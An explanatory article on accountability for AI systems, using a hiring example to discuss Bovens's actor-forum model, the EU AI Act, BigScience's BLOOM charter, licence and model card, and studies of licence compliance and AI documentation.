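# Accountability for AI systems: how ethical, legal and technical processes can be combined

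## What does it take to hold people to account for an AI system?

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people and organisations behind an AI system must explain what they did, answer questions about it and face consequences if they did it badly. Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to rank job applicants, estimate credit risk and advise on parole, and the people affected often cannot find out why a result went against them. Ethicists approach this problem by asking which values should guide the technology, lawyers by working on duties and penalties, and computer scientists by developing ways to test and record what a system does.

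The idea of accountability is much older than computers. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word to bookkeeping in Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to give him a count of what they possessed. Over the centuries this relationship reversed, and authorities now account to citizens. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) identifies Magna Carta as an early step in that reversal. Under the 1215 charter, the barons elected twenty-five of their number to monitor whether the king kept his promises. Any four of them could bring him a complaint, and the whole body could back it with force.

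Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for one post and uses a vendor's software to rank them. The vendor built the software on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters another company has published for anyone to download and adapt. The software gives one applicant a low score, nobody at the employer reads her application, and she is rejected by email. She suspects that the software marked her down for the two years she spent at home with a child. Three organisations contributed to the rejection, but she has dealt only with the employer. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "AI system" for the finished product in use, such as résumé-screening software, and treats the model as a component. In this case the system is the vendor's ranking software, and the applicant has probably never heard of the company that trained the model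 inside it.

### Actor, forum and consequence

Most of the AI literature has adopted the definition of accountability written by Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. If the applicant complains to an equality regulator, the employer is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The employer's account is its explanation of why it bought the software and how it used the scores. The regulator may doubt that explanation and ask how other applicants with career breaks fared, and it may eventually find discrimination and impose a fine.

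The wording excludes press releases, because they are addressed to nobody in particular and nobody can interrogate them. It excludes consulting the public before a decision, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. It also excludes plain control, such as a manager giving orders to staff, because an order involves no explaining. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and an organisation often faces several at once, each with its own idea of good conduct. A court would ask whether the employer broke the law, while a professional body for recruiters might ask why nobody read the application.

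Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, even if the forum never imposes one, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from briefing someone as a courtesy. He chose the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without the power to punish formally, and because forums sometimes approve of what they find. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Under this definition, a fine, a lost contract and a damaging newspaper story can all count.

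Bovens writes that the actor must feel obliged to come forward and explain itself. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) tests this condition against two cases. After the Volkswagen emissions fraud, everyone, including the company, agreed that an explanation was due. In the second case, a manufacturer releases chemicals into the local water supply and tells residents that no law obliges it to name the chemicals. On a strict reading of Bovens, the manufacturer escapes accountability simply by denying that it owes any. Johnson thinks this cannot be right. She treats accountability as a social practice, which may be well established or only half formed. The residents' demand, even if the manufacturer rejects it, helps to create the expectation that firms must answer.

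This amendment suits AI well because so many of the expectations are unsettled. Johnson contrasts AI with a bridge collapse, where investigators can ask whether a beam was flawed, whether the designers specified the wrong dimensions or whether the operators allowed too much weight, and can judge each answer against a standard. In 2022 she found few comparable standards for choosing training data, deciding when a model is accurate enough or deciding when to use one at all. So a vendor that tells the rejected applicant "our contract is with your employer" is taking a side in an open dispute, and its reply does not free it from accountability.

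Kun adds a change to the system itself as the final stage of accountability for AI. His chain starts when someone delegates a task to a system, then runs through a request for explanation, a response, debate, judgement and sanction before reaching that change. Kun quotes Bovens's earlier observation that actors anticipate bad verdicts and adjust, but there is good reason to make repair a separate step for software, because punishing a person leaves the software as it was. If the employer compensates the applicant and the vendor changes nothing, the next parent with a gap in her career will get the same low score. Kun's chain also allows stages to be skipped, so a developer who discovers the fault while preparing an answer can correct it before anyone passes judgement.

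Kun's example of failed accountability comes from Houston, Texas, where the school district bought a proprietary algorithm that scored teachers by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. The district used the scores in decisions ranging from merit pay to dismissal, but neither it nor the teachers could learn how the software calculated them. The teachers therefore bore the consequences without an explanation they could contest. They eventually won in court, and the district dropped the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

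### Transparency, responsibility and liability

People often use "transparency" as another word for accountability, and Johnson criticises much of the debate on algorithms for doing so. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability, because it can give a forum the information it needs but does not create the forum. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) adopts a distinction from an earlier review by Maranke Wieringa. Transparency is passive and leaves people to see for themselves how a thing works, whereas an accountable actor has to tell them how and why. Nor is openness a merit in itself, since a company could, as Pistilli and colleagues remark, state openly that its system collects all of its users' personal data.

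In 2020, Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for client firms. The company had promised to test every model against the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law. Under that rule, it is a sign of harm if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, and the process fails. The auditors worked with the company's code and asked five questions, including whether the company had implemented the test correctly, whether demographic data had been used in training by mistake and whether an attacker could corrupt a model. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

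Kun presents this as accountability done well, and the company was accountable to the auditors to some extent. The auditors could ask questions and make judgements, and the company had thirty days to deal with any bad finding before publication. But Kun's own diagram of the case has no debate stage, and publication was the only sanction. The company offered only transparency to a candidate whom the software had screened out. She could read the report, but none of its five questions concerned her own result, and the audit gave her no way to ask another question or to have anyone look at her application again.

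Publicity can still have effects. Bovens mentions that school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Such disclosure may become accountability once somebody starts to ask questions, though Bovens leaves the question of how often this happens to empirical research.

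"Responsibility" can mean a task assigned in advance, such as the recruiter's duty to read borderline applications, or blame after the event. Neither sense requires a forum. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi explain in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that moral responsibility may involve only a person's own judgement of their conduct, while accountability presupposes scrutiny from outside. They conclude that a person who is accountable only to herself is not accountable at all. Responsibility and accountability can each exist without the other. An engineer may know that she skipped a test and never be asked about it, and under strict liability a firm must answer for a harm even if nobody there did anything blameworthy.

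The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which Kroll (2020) retells in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, shows that a failure can be explained without any one person being blamed for it. On 4 June 1996, thirty-seven seconds after launch, a software routine tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format and crashed. The backup ran the same code, so it failed too. The guidance software then treated bad data as a deviation from course and swung the engines to their limit, and the rocket broke up, with direct losses of about $370 million. An inquiry board reconstructed the sequence. It spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers, any of whom might have caught the error, and no person or team bore the blame directly. Kroll does not regard that as necessarily a failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency answered for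 the loss as an organisation and engineering practice changed a great deal afterwards. In Kun's terms, the case still reached the last link in the chain.

Liability is narrower than any of these. It is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and is one of several consequences an actor may face. An actor can be liable while giving hardly any account of what happened. The employer's insurer might pay the applicant to stay silent, for example, and she would never learn whether the career break had counted. Some writers would still call this accountability, because they think being answerable to people means only that they can punish you. Novelli and colleagues describe such arrangements as surrogates, which keep the enforcement but drop the explanation. A surrogate may be enough for someone who mainly wants money, but it does little for later applicants.

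### Why people answer and the software does not

Under Kun's definition of accountability, a forum questions a responsible party about the AI system. This is more careful than the common claim that an algorithm should be accountable, or Kun's own complaint that today's AI is something "we cannot question". *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of the litigation over a Dutch government system, quotes a similar definition from Wieringa, in which the algorithmic system is the topic of the explanation and somebody else gives it.

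Johnson argues that an algorithm cannot be held to account because it cannot hold beliefs, have obligations, explain its conduct, respond to interrogation or face consequences. It also has no effect by itself. A parole recommendation depends on the people who designed the algorithm, those who compiled the criminal records, the staff who ran the software and the board members who acted on the score. Accountability exists to restrain power, and people hold the power to build and use the tool.

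Not everyone sees technology this way. Pistilli and colleagues cite the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who held that some technological systems may become too autonomous for humans to control and so have moral agency of their own. They also cite Michel Foucault, whose concept of the *dispositif* leads to a view of technology as an instrument of political power that shapes society. Kun cites Yuval Noah Harari, who describes AI as an alien intelligence that can often act as an agent in its own right. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 67 articles on AI accountability and found that "algorithmic actors" came up often enough to form a separate theme alongside individuals and organisations. Scholars still dispute whether something without self-awareness can be held to account. Pistilli and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but set it aside because they are looking for people who can answer for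 AI systems.

The inability to answer distinguishes software from people less clearly than it did when Johnson wrote in 2022, because a present-day language model will explain itself on request and take follow-up questions, although its explanation may not match the computation that produced the result. Her points about obligations and consequences hold up better. Retraining or deleting a model changes what happens next, but it compensates nobody, and it deters only if some person or firm loses something as a result. There is also a practical argument that does not depend on what machines are. If the employer could name the software as the accountable party, the applicant would have to seek redress from something with no money and no authority over hiring policy. One can agree with Ellul that technology slips out of individual control and still expect a company to answer for using it. The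 Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, took roughly this position in a statement that Johnson quotes, which holds that institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even where they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reach them.

The actor may be a whole organisation. Bovens observes that courts and regulators often prefer this, because they can hold a company to account for the overall outcome without first working out which employee did what. The applicant still has to work out which of three companies to pursue, which can be hard with so many parties involved.

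### What ethics, law and computer science contribute

A forum needs a standard to judge by, the power to enforce its judgement and reliable evidence of what happened. Pistilli and colleagues assign these contributions to three fields, using three questions about the use of a technology that are identical except for one verb.

| Field | Question | Typical instrument | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
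| Ethics | How *ought* this technology be used? | Ethical charter: a written statement of values | Should a career break count against anyone, and should software rank people for jobs at all? |
| Law | How *shall* this technology be used? | Statute, contract or licence | Does the ranking amount to unlawful discrimination, and who must answer for it? |
| Computer science | How *can* this technology be used? | Technical documentation, such as a model card: a short document on a model's intended use, test results and limits | Does the software lower scores for career breaks, and by how much? |

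No row of the table can replace the others. Ethical charters are vague, and even old ones conflict. The Italian version of the Hippocratic Oath forbids doctors ever to act with the aim of causing death, which closes the debate on assisted dying, while the American version has no such line. A charter also has little force by itself, since nobody can sue a company for violating a value. Pistilli and colleagues therefore want charters to take effect through binding documents. Their main example is BigScience, a volunteer project that trained an open language model under a charter, a licence and a model card.

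The law is binding, but it can permit practices that many people think are wrong. If a court accepted the practice as fair use, a developer might lawfully train an image generator on copyrighted pictures and still offend artists who never consented. Lawyers also need technical facts from engineers. Whether a language model violates someone's privacy depends partly on how likely it is to reproduce documents from its training data, and measurements of bias can help show that a system violates discrimination law.

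Measurements alone do not determine whether a result is acceptable. A test can establish that women pass at 70% of the men's rate, but US regulators chose the 80% threshold, and an engineer could not have found it in the data.

The European Union's fullest legal answer for AI is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024. The Act has four levels of risk. Hiring tools, including the CV-sorting software listed as an example on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, are in the high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. These duties fall mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and then market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority in their work. In hiring, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The company that published the underlying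 model comes under a separate chapter if the model counts as general-purpose. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU product rules, such as medical devices. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Under the regulation, if a high-risk system is already on the market when its date arrives, the high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended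 for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that already sells a hiring tool to private employers could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules well beyond 2027 if it does not significantly change the design.

Co-operation between the fields is also difficult because they mean different things by "accountability". Kroll traces the difference to what each group looks at. Engineers tend to place accountability in the machine or the process of building it, while lawyers and policy specialists look at the company or agency and at outcomes across society. With a credit score, one can ask whether the number reflects the borrower's risk of default, whether the score works properly when loan officers use it, or whether lending as a whole treats disadvantaged groups unfairly. A score may do well on the first question and badly on the last, so two experts thinking of different questions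 will misunderstand each other.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same split in the literature. Computer scientists propose technical frameworks, including toolkits that rate a system's accountability with measures such as data density, a proxy for confidence in a prediction. Legal scholars compare statutes. Researchers in information systems study how people behave when they know they will have to answer for something, and have found that they take longer over decisions. Under Bovens's definition, a data-density score is at most evidence, because it involves neither a forum nor a consequence. An earlier review that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that almost half of the papers it covered used the term "accountability" without defining it.

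Official European texts also differ in what they mean by accountability, as Novelli and colleagues found when they compared three of them. In the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, it means that whoever controls personal data must comply with the rules and be able to demonstrate it. The European Commission's expert group on AI used the word both for an overarching principle and for particular measures such as audits and redress. The AI Act, they found, doesn't define it. A vendor that advertises "accountable" hiring software may therefore mean only that the software keeps records, while a rejected applicant's lawyer may take it as a promise that somebody will answer for the decision.

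## Can a statement of values be made binding through a licence and a model card?

Many promises of accountable AI begin in ethical charters, which governments, companies and research groups have published in large numbers. Pistilli and colleagues complain that most charters describe principles and risks without explaining how to act on them, partly because a text meant for every kind of AI can't be specific about any. A hiring vendor could sign a charter that promises fairness and still not know whether its software may mark an applicant down for spending two years at home with a child.

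Vague principles also let organisations choose whichever ones suit them, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "ethics shopping". An employee who violates a company's code of ethics may face an internal sanction, but a developer that breaks a public charter it has signed has no equivalent of an employer to sanction it. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) classes many guidelines as "trust us" self-governance by companies, a label it takes from Whittaker and colleagues. In Bovens's terms, such a charter has an actor but no forum to hold it to account and no consequence for breaking the charter.

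A defender could answer that charters work by shaping the judgement of the people who write the software. Researchers have tested a version of that claim.

### Does reading a code of ethics change what developers do?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making, and in 2018 it updated the code for the first time since 1992. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested that description with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other half that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave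 them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas in random order and chose between two courses of action or answered "unsure". The researchers adapted seven of them from questions programmers posted to an online forum, on matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. In one of these, which resembled a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, the developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to carry on working at home or stay late at the office. The other four came from an earlier study of business students.

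The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked students' visits to the web page with the code, and the result held when they excluded the two who had barely looked at it. In one dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions fraud, participants were asked whether they would write software to evade a test. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code were willing to do so, as were 21 of the 56 who did not have it.

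The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do. The control group had also heard that the company held strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance, and the results might differ at a company with neither. More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal afterwards said they would have written the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories may influence developers more than principles do. But the experiment did not randomise who knew about the scandal, and the students who remembered it may already have cared more about ethical issues.

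In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) report a later randomised trial with 225 students and professionals, using a multimedia version of the same ACM code. They too found no measurable difference between participants who had seen the code and those who had not. They describe their intervention as passive and leave open whether more active teaching would work better.

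Studies outside computing are more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no effect. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) mentions 57 interviews in business, from which the interviewer concluded that fewer than half of codes influence behaviour. A 2010 meta-analysis may explain these mixed results. According to Kotzian et al., in *Effective, but not all the time*, it linked simply having a code to slightly worse conduct, if anything, but linked enforcing the code and a good ethical climate to better conduct. These are correlations, and some firms may adopt a code because they have had trouble.

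All this evidence concerns stated choices or general conduct. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined actual software in a task close to the hiring case. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. One group received training data with a realistic flaw: the sample left out some kinds of people. A second group received data without the flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample.

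Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder, an appeal to the engineers' values, made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

Together, these studies give little reason to expect much from a charter that developers only read. They do not rule out that an enforced charter could work, and the BigScience project tried to make its charter enforceable by tying it to a licence.

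### How BigScience turned a value into licence terms

BigScience ran from May 2021 to July 2022. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that writes in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Pistilli and colleagues all took part in the project and use it as their main example.

The volunteers drafted the charter by consensus, and specialists in ethics and law revised the final text. Any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object. The charter divides its values into intrinsic ones, which matter for their own sake, and extrinsic ones, which serve as means and can be replaced by the community. Openness is intrinsic, for example, and accessibility is a means to it. BigScience promised under "accessibility" to explain its research and technology to the public, especially to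 communities that had shared data. The examples include tools that need no programming, translated calls for participation and articles in the press. The drafters admitted that they could not predict every use of the model, and they referred readers to the licence and the model card for guidance on its use.

The licence, dated 19 May 2022, legally permits anyone to copy, modify and redistribute BLOOM, anywhere in the world and free of charge. Like the charter, it pairs openness with responsibility, in this case by forbidding thirteen uses listed in Attachment A. Users may not use the model to exploit minors, spread verifiably false information to harm others, impersonate people, give medical advice or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. They must also disclose that generated text comes from a machine. These conditions make it a behavioural-use licence, which lets others use a model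 except in the ways it lists. Such licences are often called RAIL, for Responsible AI License, and those that otherwise grant open access are called OpenRAIL.

Accessibility in the model card is closer to its original sense. BigScience wrote the card partly for people without technical training, and its sections open with a plain sentence about what they cover and who may find them useful. A reader can learn what the model is for, where it tends to fail and where to send questions.

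Accessibility changes meaning between the charter and the licence, although Pistilli and colleagues present it as one value carried through three documents. In the charter, it means that ordinary people can understand the work, while in the licence it means that developers can obtain the model and pass it on, which is closer to what the charter calls openness. Someone could receive everything the licence grants and still understand nothing about BLOOM. The difference matters in a dispute because a judge would start from the licence's clauses, whatever value inspired them.

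A second mismatch between the model card and the licence affects the rejected job applicant. Suppose the vendor had built its ranking software on BLOOM. The model card places "evaluating or scoring individuals, such as for employment, education, or credit" outside the model's proper scope, and that description covers the vendor's product. But Attachment A, which contains the binding restrictions, does not mention employment, so BigScience would have to rely on broader clauses. One forbids fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights. The vendor could reply that a recruiter was free to read the application and that nobody has a legal right to a job. Another forbids any use that has the effect of discriminating on legally protected grounds. This clause is more promising if the software's penalty for career breaks falls mainly on women, but somebody would have to prove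 that it does.

The drafters included other warnings from the model card in the licence. The card advises against biomedical and legal uses, and Attachment A of the licence has clauses on medical advice and the administration of justice. The licence describes the model cards as the basis of some of its restrictions, so the drafters seem to have chosen deliberately which warnings to include, or at least to have known which they left out. BigScience's clearest statement on hiring, however, is in the model card, which is only advisory.

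### How the restrictions pass to later users

An ordinary contract binds the parties who sign it, but a model may change hands several times before it reaches an employer. The BLOOM licence therefore requires each recipient to impose its restrictions on the next. Whoever shares the model must hand over a copy of the licence, give notice of the forbidden uses and include the restrictions as an enforceable provision in any agreement about the model. Users must also require the same compliance from their own users.

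In the hiring case, BigScience's licence would bind the vendor, which would have to put the restrictions into its contract with the employer. If another firm had first adapted BLOOM for office work and sold that version to the vendor, that firm would have the same duties. Offering the model over the internet counts as distribution, even if no copy is handed over. The licence also covers "derivatives", including a new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly, so the terms still apply if a developer replaces BLOOM with such a model.

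The method resembles copyleft, the rule in licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) that anyone who distributes a modified program must share it on the same terms. The BLOOM licence is looser, because recipients may add different terms for their own versions, including commercial ones, as long as they keep the use restrictions.

BigCode, a related open project for models that write code, extended the idea to documentation. Anyone who passes on its model unchanged must keep the original model card, and anyone who shares a modified version must describe the changes and supply a card of the same or better quality. The BLOOM licence has no comparable clause, so a vendor could comply with it and still drop the warning about scoring job applicants. Dropping such a warning would breach BigCode's licence. Somebody would still have to judge whether a new card was as good as the old one,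 which is difficult when so many cards are incomplete.

The BLOOM licence places most of its duties on users. It makes them accountable for what they generate, provides the model "as is" and excludes the contributors' liability to them as far as the law allows. Its parties are the BigScience participants and whoever uses the model. The applicant is not a party, and no clause gives her a right to complain to BigScience or to receive an answer from the vendor. The licence can make the vendor an actor with BigScience, and ultimately a court, as its forum, but it does not make the applicant a forum.

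### Did the chain hold?

Behavioural-use licences have spread well beyond BigScience. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Almost 650,000 of them had a licence. Of these, 12.1% had a behavioural-use licence and 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence such as MIT or Apache. Behavioural-use licences cover some of the best-known model families of recent years, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several releases from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

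The researchers describe adoption as growing, and the number of models under these licences has certainly risen. The change in the share of models that use them is harder to interpret. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that this share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the eighteen months from mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, the use of conventional licences has since grown faster.

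The same team runs a website that generates such licences. A user picks a licence type and what it will cover, receives ten mandatory restrictions and can add up to fifteen more. Between March 2024 and May 2025, with little publicity, people created 308 licences there, and about half of them customised the clauses. They chose restrictions on deception and malware most often and those on death or bodily harm least often. The researchers suspect that people find it harder to imagine a text generator causing physical injury. The site's use shows that people want to write restrictions, but not whether licensees obey them. McDuff and colleagues conclude that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking".

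Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to licence terms as datasets and models are reused. They collected the records of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, for software that used any of the 9,112 models with more than twenty "likes". They looked for the models' names in Python files and parsed the code to confirm that a program called the model and did not merely mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects that used nearly 7,000 models. They then used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each project.

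By the researchers' rules, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%) violated the model's licence, nearly always because the project carried a permissive licence without the model's restrictions. The figure counts links rather than companies or products, and one popular model can have thousands of links. Licences written specifically for machine learning, which include behavioural-use licences, were carried over least often. Only 0.4% of links from models under these licences led to a project with a licence of the same kind, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences.

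To judge so many pairs, the researchers built a rule engine called LicenseRec. It treats a licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict when one requires something the other prohibits, as when a model's licence requires developers to share source code and the application's licence forbids it. For ordinary software licences, the researchers started from an existing compatibility table. They added the official rules for Creative Commons licences and then worked through the machine-learning licences by hand.

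The engine can also suggest a fix. It lists the licences compatible with each component of an application and keeps only those that appear on every list. If one component allows licences A, B and C for the finished product and another allows B, C and D, the developer may choose B or C. If no licence remains, the developer has to replace a component. The engine ranks the remaining licences by how common they are in practice.

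LicenseRec found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so in most cases the developer could have made a lawful choice but picked another. The paper's abstract describes these conflicts as ones the engine "can solve", but no developer changed a licence as a result. The percentage also does not measure how accurately the engine detects violations, because it covers only conflicts already detected. At the earlier step from datasets to models, the figure was 78.0%.

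The 35.5% violation rate depends largely on the rule that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code is under a different licence. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older compatibility tables to the same links, they found violations in only 1.1% and 3.2% of them. They attribute the gap to the fact that the older tables do not account for machine-learning licences. The breakdown of violations supports this explanation, since links from a machine-learning licence to a permissive one make up 84.9% of them, and without these links the rate would fall to about 5%.

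That rule is a fair reading of a licence like BLOOM's, which obliges users to bind their own users. It may still be harsh on a programmer who publishes a short script that fetches a model by name. The programmer has not given anyone the model, and whoever runs the script downloads it from Hugging Face, which displays the licence. A court might find no breach, or a trivial one. The researchers also acknowledge that the audit relies on licence labels that developers enter on Hugging Face, which may be wrong. On the other hand, they counted only direct contradictions between terms, and a more cautious lawyer could find more problems.

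Even on the strict reading, the audit shows that notices were missing, not that anyone misused the software. A project may omit the list of forbidden uses and still avoid them all, or include the list and ignore it. But the licence relies on these notices to inform people far from the original developer. An employer three steps down the chain cannot respect restrictions that nobody has passed on, and by this measure hardly anybody does so.

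### Objections, and what the licences' authors reply

Supporters of open-source software object on principle to licences that forbid particular uses. Their movement defines free software by four freedoms, and such licences contradict the first, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, set out to define open-source AI partly in response to the spread of these behavioural-use licences. Its definition reaffirms the four freedoms.

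Use restrictions also create practical problems, because they can carry over to anything built on the licensed material. The developers of the Dolma dataset first released it under a licence with use restrictions and later switched to one without them, which allowed OLMo, a family of models trained on the data, to be released under the permissive Apache licence. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was first released with restrictions, which were later dropped and then reintroduced. McDuff and colleagues read these reversals as a sign that developers care about how people use their models but find untested clauses risky.

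In reply to the objection of principle, they accept that restrictive licences might slow research or cause confusion, and they don't want to make use restrictions compulsory. They defend them as an option for developers who would otherwise have to choose between releasing a model to everyone for everything and keeping it closed, and they avoid calling the result open source. This answers the complaint about definitions well enough, but it is less help to a developer who wants to combine components when one of them carries thirteen prohibitions. Some public bodies also prefer restrictions. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, favours highly open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

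Lawyers also question whether a court would enforce the clauses. McDuff and colleagues concede that no court had yet tested them. Pistilli and colleagues point out that most licences rely on a valid copyright claim, and that the consequences of a breach vary between countries and even between American states. The nearest precedents concern open-source software. German courts, and a US federal appeals court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, have treated a breach of an open-source licence as copyright infringement. In France, the copyright holder must choose between suing for infringement and suing for breach of contract. A case against Vizio, still pending when Pistilli and her co-authors wrote in 2023, relied on contract law. A model's trained parameters are further from what copyright traditionally covers than program code is. If a court held that copyright did not protect them, a licensor would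 have to rely on contract law, and would face the added problem of showing that a distant user had agreed to the terms.

Pistilli and colleagues leave enforcement outside the scope of their paper and hope that norms will lead people to comply. Programmers broadly know what the GPL and MIT licences require, and most comply without consulting a lawyer. Use restrictions could become equally familiar if enough models had similarly worded ones. McDuff and colleagues report some evidence that licences are converging. Several popular licences share much of their text, most of the restrictions come from a list of about 25, and the engineering association IEEE has published a standard for them.

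The GitHub audit is evidence against this hope, at least for now. If norms could replace enforcement by courts, developers would pass the restrictions on without being forced to, but they did so in only 0.4% of cases. They kept copyleft terms in only a quarter of cases, even though copyleft has had decades to become a norm and has been enforced through lawsuits. One could object that behavioural-use licences were only a few years old and their wording had barely settled. That is a reason to repeat the measurement later, but until someone does, the claim that the norm will take hold remains a prediction.

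The hardest objection is that nobody polices how the models are used, and the people who drafted the licences largely agree with their critics on this. Software that scans code can find a model's name in a public project, but it cannot determine whether the finished product ranks recipes or job applicants. McDuff and colleagues propose public forums where people could report violations, and technical marks that would let a developer recognise its own model or the model's output. They add that without such tools, some developers may try to make a model perform badly in certain areas so that users keep to the licence. Large companies may be able to monitor their users, but academics and small organisations often cannot, and BigScience was a temporary alliance of volunteers.

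A licensor would most naturally learn of a breach through a complaint from somebody harmed. The rejected applicant is poorly placed to complain, because she has only the employer's email and no reason to think that a BigScience model played any part in the decision. The vendor knows that it did, but would have to report its own breach.

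## What should be written down about an AI system, and how well is it done?

The vendor in the hiring case knows which model its software contains, what data it used for training and what its own tests found. The applicant knows none of this, and the employer may not know much more. If the vendor wrote these facts down before selling the software, a regulator or court can later compare them with what happened. Otherwise an investigator has to rely on what the vendor's staff remember and are willing to reveal.

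### Who writes each document, and for whom

A datasheet describes a dataset for developers who may want to train a model on it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea and took the name from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply datasheets with their components. The people who assemble the data write the datasheet, ideally when they release the data. It should cover where the data came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. If the vendor trained its software on an employer's past hiring decisions, the datasheet should record who made those decisions and how many of the applicants had career breaks. A developer who reads this may suspect that the data reflect an old prejudice.

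A model card does the same for a trained model. The developer writes it when releasing the model and can update it later. Its main readers are other developers deciding whether to use the model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) lists seven usual sections: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. Pistilli and colleagues regard the card as a norm that also influences development, because a developer who expects to report results for different social groups has a reason to improve the weaker results.

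The companies that build the most capable general models, often called frontier laboratories, publish system cards with new releases. A system card reports the company's tests of the model's abilities and risks, sometimes with results from outside evaluators. System cards began as voluntary documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the role of any outside evaluators, and the steps they took under their own safety frameworks. Developers can comply by disclosing this information in a system card or model card, according to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

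The AI Act requires a longer document, the technical file, for every high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write the file before the system goes on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. The file must show national authorities and notified bodies that the system meets the Act's requirements. Notified bodies are independent organisations that assess some products before sale. Small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendments somewhat larger ones, may give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. Article 11 gives the public no right to see the file, so the rejected applicant could not get it by asking the vendor.

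A company that trains a general-purpose model has separate duties, and the EU's code of practice offers a way to meet them. Companies that sign the code must document a model by the time they put it on the market. They may use a standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes for each field show whether the answer may go to the AI Office (which supervises these models for the Commission), national authorities or "downstream providers" (companies that build the model into their own systems). For example, the AI Office may receive the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the others receive only a range.

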